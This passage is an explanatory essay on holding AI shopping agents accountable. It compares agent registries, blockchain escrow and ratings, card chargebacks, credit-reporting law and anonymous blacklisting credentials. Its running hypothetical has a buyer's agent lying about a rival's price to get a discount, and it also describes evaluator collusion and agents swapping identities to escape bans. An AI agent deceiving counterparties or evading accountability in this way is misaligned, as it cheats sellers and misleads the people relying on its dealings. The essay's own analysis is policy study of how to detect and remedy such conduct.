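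In Web Bot Auth, an agent's identifier is the address of a key directory, so a registrar can take down the agent's identity by suspending the domain, even though registrars play only a small role in a purchase. ICANN already has a procedure for disputes over names, in which an independent panel decides rather than the registrar. The panel can cancel or transfer a domain that somebody registered in bad faith to exploit a trademark, and the registrar must carry out the decision unless the holder goes to court within ten business days. But the panel decides only who should have the name, so the soda seller could not use this procedure to complain about a lie.

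A government-backed body could help with operators that change companies. *The Know-Your-Business Business* (Birch, 2026) describes the Legal Entity Identifier, a global company number that the G20 and the Financial Stability Board introduced after the 2008 financial crisis. Each number links to the company's legal name, address, and direct and ultimate parents, which the company must renew every year. Just over three million identifiers exist, while one commercial database tracks more than 625 million companies, so only about one company in 200 has an identifier. The parent data also covers only companies that include the subsidiary in their accounts, so a fraudster who personally owned two companies would not show up as the parent of either.

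### Experian's registry of agents

Experian, a credit bureau that also sells identity checks and fraud detection, has gone further than most of these candidates towards recording conduct. On 30 April 2026 it launched Agent Trust, a Know Your Agent framework (Experian, 2026). The framework links a verified consumer, the consumer's device and the agent, so that a business can trace a purchase to a person. It then issues a token for the transaction that combines identity, consent and fraud risk. A separate Agent Registry keeps a score for each agent, which changes with the agent's behaviour and other risk signals.

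Several companies run the system together. Skyfire, the company developing KYAPay, supplies the signed identity token. Experian compares the token with its consumer data and adds a risk score. Cloudflare checks the result before the request reaches the shop's server. Skyfire says Williams-Sonoma and Bose were piloting the system at launch.

Experian's *Trust is the foundation of agentic commerce* says businesses can use the registry's scores to approve known agents and to challenge or block those they can't verify. If a complaint from the soda seller lowered the supply agent's score, every other seller using the registry could act on the lower score.

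Experian doesn't say which behaviour affects a score, how a seller would report a lie, or how an operator could contest a score. The example in *Experian Agent Trust* (Peters, 2026) is an agent that finds a pair of headphones and buys them once its user approves. The system confirms that the agent acts for a verified person, but the example involves no bargaining.

In October 2026, the bot-detection company DataDome joined the scheme. According to Rijo (2026), in *Experian's checks on AI shopping agents gain DataDome behavior monitoring*, DataDome assesses throughout a visit whether an agent's actions fit the authority its user gave it. This could catch an agent hijacked halfway through a purchase. It would probably miss the soda lie, because the restaurant chain had authorised the agent to get a low price. The announcement did not include a price, launch customer or technical specification.

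The registry may also not cover the restaurant chain. FinTech Global's *Experian adds Akamai to AI agent trust ecosystem* (2026) reports that the registry scores "human-bonded" agents, and Experian says the bond is with a verified consumer. Skyfire argues that its identity tokens work equally well for purchases between businesses, and it already uses them this way with other partners.

Merchants on a shared blacklist struggle to do business, as PayCompass and others have long described, and a closed score for agents could make operators similarly dependent on the registry that keeps it. theCUBE Research's *The Agent Economy Is Building Itself a Credit Bureau* objects that an operator can't audit why its agent's score changed, choose what the registry observes or appeal the result. The agent's ability to trade would depend on a registry that charges for each query. Infrastructure firms such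 as Cloudflare can also enforce the score before a merchant sees the request, which makes the registry's decisions hard to avoid. How hard depends partly on how much traffic the firm handles, and estimates of Cloudflare's share of internet traffic range from about 20% (Experian) to about 60% (Skyfire).

Operators can't easily game a secret formula, and Experian is a large, identifiable company that a court can order to correct a file. The complaint about appeals is harder to answer. Secrecy doesn't help an honest operator whose agent loses points because of a false report.

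theCUBE Research would replace held scores with signed credentials that agents carry, and record every downgrade in a public log. Credentials would work for favourable evidence, but an operator would not carry a signed statement that its agent lied. The log is more promising, since operators could see when and why a registry had downgraded an agent, and outsiders could count how often it reversed its decisions. The article promotes Agentcy Labs, which offers to keep a log of this kind. It also argues that deciding disputes and paying for harm are jobs for separate parties, because a company that holds the evidence should not also issue the verdict.

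Another proposal, *AGTP-TRUST* (2026), would keep the credit-bureau model but standardise it. This individual draft submitted to the IETF sets rules for a score's range, its freshness and the signature that binds it to an agent. Sellers could then more easily compare several registries' scores for the same agent, but they would still have to decide which one to believe if the scores disagreed.

### The soda complaint and card chargebacks

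A chargeback reverses a card payment. The cardholder complains to the bank that issued the card, and the bank decides whether the complaint fits one of the reasons the card network allows. If it does, the bank claims the money from the seller's bank, which normally takes it from the seller. The seller can respond with evidence, such as a delivery record. If the banks still disagree, the network decides, and its fees can exceed the value of a small order.

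The soda seller can't use this procedure, because only the cardholder's side can start it. The restaurant chain got its soda for $200 and has no reason to complain. The seller could sue the chain or ask the marketplace to act, but the card system offers no way to report that a buyer bargained dishonestly.

Chargebacks work better when the agent that lied was acting for the seller. If a seller's agent had promised sugar-free soda and the cans contained sugar, the restaurant chain could dispute the payment because the goods didn't match the description. It would send its bank the agent's message and a photograph of a can. If the seller denied that its agent had written the message, a signature covering the text would be useful evidence.

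Even so, the result would go on the merchant's account rather than the agent's record, so people might not notice that one company's software was misdescribing goods for many merchants.

### An evaluator with the last word

Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ERC-8183*, propose a way to hold payment in escrow on Ethereum and similar blockchains until somebody has checked the work. A job normally goes as follows:

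1. The client creates a job, and names an evaluator and a deadline.
2. The client puts the agreed payment into a smart contract.
3. The provider submits the work, usually as a digest of a file stored elsewhere.
4. The evaluator either releases the payment to the provider or refunds the client.

Once the client has funded the job, it can't take the money back on its own, which protects a provider who has started work. If the evaluator does nothing before the deadline, anyone can then trigger a refund.

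In the soda purchase, the supply agent would be the client and the soda seller the provider. The evaluator would check that 200 cans had arrived before releasing the $200. It would have no reason to ask what the agent had said about another supplier's price.

The outcome would also leave the agent's record clean. Crapis and colleagues recommend, but don't require, that implementations pass results to ERC-8004. They suggest that a completed job count in the provider's favour, and the only negative signal they suggest for a client is a mild one for letting a job expire without evaluating it. An agent could therefore lie in every negotiation without getting a bad mark from this system, as long as it paid for what it ordered.

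The evaluator is more useful when the provider's honesty is in doubt, but its decision is final. It may attach a digest of its evidence, though the contract doesn't require it to. Crapis and colleagues warn that a malicious evaluator can decide however it likes, and they exclude dispute resolution and arbitration from the standard.

Developers on Ethereum's forum describe two ways to abuse *ERC-8183*. The standard lets the client be its own evaluator, so a dishonest client can receive good work, reject it and get its money back. Or a provider can secretly control the evaluator through a second address, deliver nothing and approve its own payment. The blockchain would then show a completed job, and ERC-8004 might receive a good rating for the provider.

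The sample code published with the standard adds a smaller bias, because it pays an evaluator's fee only when the evaluator approves the work. With a 2% fee, an evaluator would earn $4 for approving a $200 job and nothing for rejecting it.

One team on the forum has built a version that draws evaluators at random from a pool, favoring those with larger stakes. Evaluators must wait about 24 hours after depositing their stake before receiving jobs. This design prevents a client from choosing itself as evaluator, but a dishonest provider can still join the pool. A provider with 5% of the stake would evaluate about one in 20 of its own jobs. On $200 jobs, it could make an average of $10 per job by delivering nothing, before costs and penalties. The contract could exclude the provider's address, but not a second address that the same person controls.

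Taking a bad evaluator's stake would discourage this, but somebody would first have to decide that the evaluator was wrong. A participant in the discussion suggests that an optional arbitrator above the evaluator could re-examine a completed job. The same participant is working on ERC-8210, a related proposal that would let victims claim compensation from collateral locked in advance, with a separate claims resolver deciding whether to pay. This would be close to an appeal, though the resolver would also have to be independent of the parties.

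### A reply that changes nothing

ERC-8004 is the only one of the three systems in which the soda seller can complain directly, for instance by giving the supply agent a 10 for honesty. The restaurant chain can reply with a link to its evidence, perhaps an invoice showing a price of $1.00, but nobody rules on the dispute. Only the address that gave the rating can revoke it, and the reply has no score, so the average stays the same. Readers or scoring services may consider the reply, but the operator may have to persuade each of them separately.

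A false rating hurts newcomers most under this system. If an agent has three ratings of 95, a false 10 lowers its average to about 74, but it would hardly change the average of an agent with a long history. The revocation rule also allows extortion, since a dishonest reviewer can post the 10 and then offer to withdraw it for money.

Letting the operator delete bad ratings would be worse, because every dishonest operator would do so. ERC-8004's designers wanted a lasting public record, and the text Ethereum publishes describes the permanence of links and digests as a safeguard for auditing. But an appeal would not have to erase anything. The registry could keep the original rating, add a ruling and leave the rating out of the score, as it already does when a reviewer revokes one. It would be harder to agree on who could issue the ruling.

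| | Card chargeback | ERC-8183 escrow | ERC-8004 rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the soda seller complain about the lie? | No | No, the evaluator only decides on the job | Yes |
| Who decides? | The buyer's bank, then the network if the banks disagree | The evaluator | Nobody; each reader judges |
| On what evidence? | Documents from both sides | Whatever the evaluator considers | Files that either side links to |
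| What if one side or the evaluator does nothing? | A seller that doesn't respond normally loses | The client can get a refund | The rating stays |
| Is there an appeal? | The network can arbitrate | No | No |
| Does the decision reach the agent's record? | It counts against the merchant | Only if the software passes it to a registry | There is no decision, but the rating is there from the start |

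### A blacklist for merchants

In the card industry, a bad record already follows a business from one bank to another. Mastercard runs a list called MATCH (Member Alert to Control High-Risk Merchants). When a bank stops handling a merchant's card payments for certain reasons, such as fraud or excessive chargebacks, it adds the merchant to the list. Other banks check the list before accepting a new merchant. Each entry also identifies the business's main owners, so an owner can't escape it just by starting another company.

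PayCompass, a payments company, says that all payment processors use the MATCH list and that entries last five years. A merchant usually has to persuade the bank that listed it to request removal, so the bank that made the listing also judges the appeal. According to Designerly's *How to Get off the MATCH List (And Avoid Being Blacklisted Again)*, one exception is a business listed for failing to meet card-security standards, which can fix the problem and apply for removal itself if the bank won't.

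The Green Sheet, a payments trade magazine, reported in December 2025 that Mastercard had clarified when banks can list a merchant for excessive chargebacks. The merchant's chargeback ratio must exceed 1.5% and its Mastercard chargebacks must total at least $5,000 in the period measured, so one or two disputes alone aren't enough. The magazine predicted that more merchants would use transaction data to challenge entries that didn't meet these criteria.

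A similar threshold for agents would protect a small operator from a single false report. If its agents made 50 purchases and drew one complaint about a $70 loss, the complaint rate would be 2%, but the amount would be far below $5,000. The threshold could also protect a large dishonest operator. If its agents made 10,000 purchases and cheated 1,000 sellers out of $70 each, they would gain $70,000. If one victim in ten complained, the complaints would total $7,000 but cover only 1% of purchases, so the operator would stay off the list.

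MATCH lists businesses that accept cards, so it wouldn't record either operator's conduct as a buyer. Its most useful lesson for an agent registry is that a bad record is effective when others must check it before doing business. It also shows that a serious penalty can come with a weak appeals process.

### What credit-reporting law would protect

The US Fair Credit Reporting Act gives people stronger rights against the companies that keep files on them. A credit bureau must follow reasonable procedures to ensure the "maximum possible accuracy" of its reports. If someone disputes an entry, the bureau must investigate for free, normally within 30 days, and ask the business that supplied the information to check it. The bureau must correct or delete information it finds to be inaccurate or can't verify. If the entry stays, the person can add a short statement to the file. The bureau must remove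 most negative information after seven years.

Businesses that rely on a report have duties too. A lender that refuses someone credit because of a report must tell the applicant and name the bureau that supplied it. The applicant can then get a free copy and dispute any mistakes. Loosemore similarly advises organisations to give a reason when they refuse an agent's request. Otherwise, an operator whose agent stopped getting offers might never learn that a complaint was the cause.

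These rules would reverse the default in ERC-8004. If the soda seller had the email but no proof of the other supplier's price, a bureau that couldn't verify the lie would have to delete the entry. In practice, the bureau might ask the seller and treat its repeated accusation as confirmation. The entry's subject could sue, but a lawsuit over one can of soda, or even 200, would make little sense.

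The Act defines a consumer as an individual, so neither the restaurant chain nor the software company that runs its agent would have these rights. An ordinary person with a shopping agent has a better argument, especially if the bureau links the agent's score to that person. But the Act covers reports that businesses use for certain purposes, including decisions on credit, insurance and employment, and some transactions that the consumer starts. Companies often sell identity checks and fraud scores as outside the Act. It is therefore open to argument whether the Act covers an agent's trust score, and the answer may depend on how sellers use the score.

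Companies do have other remedies. In *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), the US Supreme Court upheld a $350,000 award to a construction company after a credit-reporting agency falsely told five subscribers that the company had filed for bankruptcy. An operator could also sue over a false statement that its agent had committed fraud. A drop from 80 to 60 in a secret score would be much harder to challenge, because the operator would first have to find out what the score meant and why it was wrong.

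Contracts or laws could close the gap. A registry could promise every operator a copy of the operator's file, a deadline for investigating disputes and an independent reviewer. Payment networks could require these promises before using the registry's scores. The promises would protect operators of any size, but only as long as the registry chose to keep them or was required to.

### Who may complain?

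The lie harms the restaurant chain's current supplier as well as the soda seller. The supplier loses an order because a rival matched a price that the supplier never offered. Since the supplier wasn't a party to the new deal, it can't dispute the payment or take part in escrow for it. It could post a rating under ERC-8004, but not if ratings required proof of a payment in the disputed deal.

Yet this supplier has the best evidence, because its invoices show that it charged $1.35. The two suppliers are competitors, so they would risk breaking competition law if they compared prices directly. An independent reviewer could ask for the invoices in confidence and publish only whether the quote was true. If the restaurant chain refused to provide its own copy, the reviewer could count the refusal against the chain, whereas a smart contract has no way to obtain a document from an unwilling party.

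Other victims may never have dealt with the agent. In Arbel and colleagues' story, a home assistant's copies end up using a defence contractor's network. The contractor was never a customer, so a system that accepted reports only from customers would exclude it. Such a system would also exclude someone whom an agent impersonated to make a purchase.

The argument against opening the channel to everyone is that complaints take little effort to write and a lot to check. AI is already making them easier to write. Loosemore reports that objections to property-tax valuations in one Dutch municipality rose by 400% after a company launched an AI platform to file them. Many of those objections may have been justified, but somebody still had to read them. A dishonest competitor could use the same technology to send a registry thousands of plausible reports.

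False complaints could outnumber true ones even if few sellers make them. If agents lie in 1% of 10,000 deals and sellers notice and report half the lies, the registry receives 50 true complaints. If 1% of sellers in the other 9,900 deals also complain, because they regret the price or want to hurt a rival, it receives 99 false ones. Only about a third of the complaints would be true. People outside the deals could also file complaints, both true and false.

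Requiring a deposit would discourage mass complaints, but it would also discourage honest people who had lost little. Limiting complaints to the parties in a deal would be easier to enforce, but it would exclude the current supplier and the contractor. A better approach would be to accept reports from anyone but keep them out of an agent's score until the operator has had a chance to respond. Parties could prove their place in the deal with a receipt, while outsiders would need other evidence, such as an invoice or a log. People whose complaints the registry dismisses should also be able to ask for a second review, since a registry that operators pay may be too quick to believe the operators.

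Reviewing every small dispute separately would still cost too much. If 100 sellers reported similar lies by the same operator's agents, a reviewer could examine the complaints together. Even if that took 40 hours at $40 an hour, it would cost $1,600, compared with $7,000 in losses. Until it had enough complaints to review together, the registry would have to store the earlier ones without treating them as proven.

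## What would a portable record reveal about the people behind an agent?

A registry can find a pattern in small complaints only if an identifier links those about the same agent or operator. That identifier would also link honest dealings, which can reveal a lot about the person the agent serves.

Flanagan gives the example of an agent looking for a flight that suits its user's medical condition, costs less than a certain amount and gets the user to a job interview without the employer finding out. No company involved needs to know all of this. But if the agent used one permanent identifier with the airline, a pharmacy and a recruitment site, the three could work it out by combining their records. On a public registry, anyone could see that these companies had rated the agent, which would expose the user even if all three ratings were excellent.

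A record can follow an agent only if somebody can link the agent's dealings, and whoever can link them can also build a profile of the person or company it acts for. The risk is greatest when an agent serves one person. A restaurant chain risks less because company registrations are mostly public, though its orders might still interest a competitor.

### Hiding only the name

In *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) describe a national identity system for agents in China, which they helped build and which was due to launch in the third quarter of 2026. The Ministry of Public Security checks a person's identity and passes a code to the State Information Center, a separate agency. The Center links the code to the person's agents but never learns the person's name. Platforms learn only that a verified person is behind an agent. To get the name, a legal authority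 has to compel both agencies, one after the other. He, Shan and colleagues acknowledge that this barrier is legal and not technical, because both agencies belong to the same state.

Each agent's identifier is public and the same everywhere, so platforms can still pool what they know about the agent. If an agent books one household's appointments, the bookings themselves may identify the household, and He and colleagues say no identity system can prevent that. But platforms can't build a lasting record of the person, because someone whose agent they ban can register another, and platforms can't tell that the two agents have the same principal. The Center can cut off all of a person's agents at once, but only government agencies may ask it to.

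### Showing less to each seller

Selective disclosure lets an agent show a seller only some fields of a credential. The issuer computes a separate digest for each field, mixing in a random number so that nobody can guess the contents, and signs the list of digests. The agent can reveal the field "may spend up to $300" and its random number while leaving the principal's name as a digest. Chan and colleagues suggest, for example, that only government authorities might see who an agent's user is. They also warn that anyone who receives this information can pass it on.

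Sellers can link purchases even when the name is hidden, because the issuer's signature on the credential is the same each time. Porcelli (2026), in *Clear Human Web*, notes that an issuer can supply many copies of a credential for the agent to use once each. This stops sellers from matching them, but an issuer that colluded with a seller could still recognise the copies.

An agent can also use a different identifier with each seller, as it does under KYAPay, though this stops sellers from warning one another about the agent. The agent's software could compute each identifier from a secret and the seller's domain name. Even a single seller may lose track of an agent that can replace its identifier. The EU's new digital identity wallets must offer site-specific pseudonyms, but Porcelli reports that the current design lets users delete one and get another at the same site.

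### Proving a clean record without showing it

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. An agent could use one to show that it had no upheld complaints in the past year without revealing where it had operated.

As a small example of the basic method, suppose the agent's secret number is 7. For one purchase, it takes 3, computes 3⁷ = 2,187, divides by 23 and keeps the remainder, 2. The pair (3, 2) is its ticket for that purchase. For the next purchase, it takes 4 and gets the ticket (4, 8). With numbers hundreds of digits long, nobody could tell that the two tickets came from the same secret.

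To prove that it knows the secret behind (3, 2), the agent picks a random number, 5, and sends the remainder of 3⁵, which is 13. The seller replies with another random number, 3. The agent answers with 5 + 3 × 7 = 26. The seller then checks that 3²⁶ and 13 × 2³ leave the same remainder, and both leave 12. The answer doesn't reveal the 7, because the seller never sees the 5.

Tsang, Au and colleagues (2007), in *Blacklistable Anonymous Credentials*, used tickets like these to let websites ban users without knowing who they are. Applied to the soda seller, their system would work as follows:

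1. An issuer gives each user one credential, tied to a secret that only the user knows.
2. When an agent arrives, the seller sends it a blacklist of tickets from earlier purchases that went wrong.
3. The agent checks whether any of the tickets came from its own secret. If one did, it leaves, and the seller learns only that somebody on the blacklist tried to come back.
4. Otherwise, the agent sends a new ticket. It proves that it has a valid credential, that the new ticket came from its secret and that none of the tickets on the blacklist did.
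5. The seller stores the ticket with the order. If it later discovers a lie, it adds the ticket to the blacklist.

For the last proof in step 4, the agent works out what each blacklisted ticket would have been if it were the agent's own, and divides that value by the actual ticket. The result is 1 only if the two match. The agent then raises the result to a random power, which leaves a 1 unchanged but turns any other value into a random one, and proves that it did the arithmetic correctly.

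This would suit the soda seller well. The seller could decide for itself what counts as misconduct and act on a lie it discovered months later. No third party could reveal the buyer's name.

The main drawback is speed, because the agent has to process every ticket on the blacklist. On a 2007 desktop computer, the check took 0.06 seconds with an empty blacklist and 4.5 seconds with 1,600 tickets. At that rate, 100,000 tickets would take more than four and a half minutes per purchase. Modern computers are much faster, but the work still grows in proportion to the list. *The End Of Universal Lifelong Identifiers* (2025) outlines a design that stores blocked identities in a tree of digests, which should make long lists much quicker to check. But somebody would have to find out which identity was behind an anonymous purchase before it could be blocked.

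By default, each ticket in Tsang and colleagues' system works for only one seller's blacklist. A small change would let sellers share tickets, so that an agent that lied to one seller could be blocked by many. But sharing could also reveal an agent's past dealings. If a seller borrowed only a clinic's blacklist and an agent failed the check, the seller would know that the agent had dealt with the clinic. A blacklist combined from thousands of sellers would reveal less but take longer to check.

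A ban is also a crude response to one false quote. *BLACR* (Au, Tsang and colleagues, 2011) therefore gives each ticket on a list a positive or negative score. For each ticket, the agent encrypts the score if the ticket is its own and zero if not, and proves that it has done this correctly. The seller can add the encrypted numbers without reading them, and the agent proves that the total is above the seller's threshold.

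To support the claim "no upheld complaints in a year", an independent reviewer could publish the tickets from all complaints it upheld that year, with a score of −1 each. Sellers would then require proof that the total is zero. This proof has to cover every ticket on the list, unlike a collection of receipts chosen by the operator.

Sellers could also keep separate lists for bargaining and payment, or penalise repeat offences more heavily. In one of Au and colleagues' examples, a user's three offences score 2, 3 and 2. If the second counts double and the third triple, the total is 14 instead of 7. The seller can apply this rule without knowing that one person committed all three offences.

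### A hidden balance for agents

Browser companies are now adapting anonymous credentials to agents. Mozilla's *PACT* (2026) describes a system that Mozilla is designing with Cloudflare, Google's Chrome team and others. *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026), an individual draft submitted to the IETF, sets out how such a system would work.

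A website, such as one where someone has a paid subscription, gives that person's browser an endorsement. The browser exchanges the endorsement for a credential from a "moderator", which controls access to one or more other sites. The moderator learns only that the endorsement came from one of the websites it trusts. The credential contains a hidden balance. On each visit, the moderator learns only whether the balance is above a threshold, then replaces the credential with one whose balance is higher or lower, depending on how the visitor behaved. It can't link one visit to another.

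If a moderator covers many sites, bad behaviour on one reduces access to all of them. An agent can carry its user's credential, and the user then bears the consequences of what the agent does. This is close to a portable record that doesn't expose the user, but it is meant to limit how many requests bots can make. The scheme would be hard to use against a lie the seller discovered a week later, because the moderator couldn't tell which credential to mark down. Tsang and colleagues made a similar objection to an earlier scheme that renewed tokens at the end of each session.

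A user with several endorsements could also start again. Schlesinger and colleagues calculate that someone with E endorsements who can make X requests before losing a credential can make X × E requests in total. By the same logic, a buyer with five endorsements who lost a credential after every lie could tell five lies. The websites that issue endorsements therefore have to ration them.

### One credential per person

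Each of these systems fails if a banned user can easily get a new credential. *Differential Trust* (2026), another anonymous-credential design, likewise acknowledges that stopping Sybil attacks requires outside limits on how many credentials each party gets.

Personhood credentials, which Adler, Hitzig and colleagues proposed in 2024, would provide such a limit. They resemble Friedman and Resnick's once-in-a-lifetime identifiers, because each issuer gives a real person only one and the holder can use it anonymously. A person could still have three credentials at a site that accepted three issuers. The credential also can't show whether the person or an AI agent is using it. That is a weakness for a website that wants only human visitors, but it doesn't matter to a seller that accepts agents and wants to limit each principal to one identity.

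Porcelli reviews what has happened since. World, which scans people's irises, says it has verified about 18 million people. EU member states must offer their residents free identity wallets by December 2026, and each wallet will contain official identity data unique to one person within that country. These wallets don't yet meet the requirements for a personhood credential, because they don't limit a person to one pseudonym per site and the EU's sample wallet app doesn't have zero-knowledge proofs switched on.

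Porcelli proposes a system that could start with existing wallets. An issuer would check the wallet and sign a limited number of anonymous tokens without seeing them, and the person or their agent would spend one at each site. But these tokens couldn't support a record of conduct, because a cheated site wouldn't know whom to report and the issuer would never see the visit.

People can also sell or rent their credentials. Idena, an earlier project, verified that its users were human by having them all take tests at the same time. By May 2022, 23 parties controlled at least about 40% of its accounts, and most of these groups paid people for access to their keys, if they paid them at all. A fraudster could similarly hire someone with a clean record, though each person would have only one record to sell.

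### What a proof can't hide or fix

A proof of good standing is only as reliable as the list of complaints behind it. If the soda seller never notices the lie, the agent can still prove that it has no upheld complaints. If a dishonest seller puts an honest buyer's ticket on the list, the buyer can contest the complaint only by showing which purchase was its own. It then loses its anonymity for that purchase.

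An agent's requests may also reveal its principal. Suppose 300 people take the flight in Flanagan's example, one in 50 of them needs the same medical help, and one in ten flies home the same evening. If the two are unrelated, we would expect about 0.6 passengers to fit both descriptions (300 ÷ 50 ÷ 10). An employer who knew about the medical condition could probably pick out the booking without seeing a name.

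Proofs can narrow down the possible agents in the same way. Thousands of agents might be able to prove that they have no upheld complaints, but perhaps only one could also prove that it had placed 500 orders for a rare medicine. Schlesinger and colleagues suggest that browser companies could block a credential until enough people hold one like it. This would protect early users but make it harder for a new scheme to get started.

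Many purchases can't be anonymous. The soda seller needs a delivery address, and card payments often come with a customer identifier. Anonymous proofs would be more useful for buying a subscription to an online service than for buying 200 cans of soda.

### Should unidentified agents keep access?

People disagree about whether ordinary services should admit agents that don't identify themselves. Companies selling identity systems for agents treat "no anonymous agents" as a basic requirement, according to He and colleagues. Loosemore recommends that organisations turn away any declared agent without a valid operator's signature. Chan and colleagues say unidentified AI systems should still be able to use services, but suggest limiting how often they can make financial transactions.

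The argument for refusing anonymous agents is that a site can't ban a visitor it can't recognise. *Nymble*, by Tsang, Kapadia and colleagues, describes how website administrators faced this problem with Tor, a network that hides users' internet addresses. They couldn't block individual vandals, so they blocked everyone who used Tor. Sites that can't single out bad agents may likewise block all agents.

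Refusing agents without a traceable identity would also shut out people with good reasons for privacy. Flanagan mentions people who need an agent's help with websites because of a disability. They would have to let companies track them or do without the help.

Anonymous credentials offer a compromise, but some people won't have them. Porcelli's system would exclude anyone without an EU wallet, including residents of other countries. A critical essay on Mozilla's system, also called *PACT* (2026), argues that it would harm Tor users, security researchers, archivists and people with less common browsers, because they have no relationship with an issuer. Mozilla replies that sites could still offer these visitors a puzzle or an account, as they do today. But puzzles are a weak fallback, since Mozilla says bots now solve them faster than people do.

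How much a record reveals should probably depend on what the agent requests. An unidentified agent that pays the listed price in advance poses little risk to the soda seller. If the agent requests a discount based on a rival's quote, the seller could accept a proof of good standing in place of an invoice. An agent that offered neither could still buy anonymously at $1.35 a can, and its principal would then be paying 35 cents a can for privacy.
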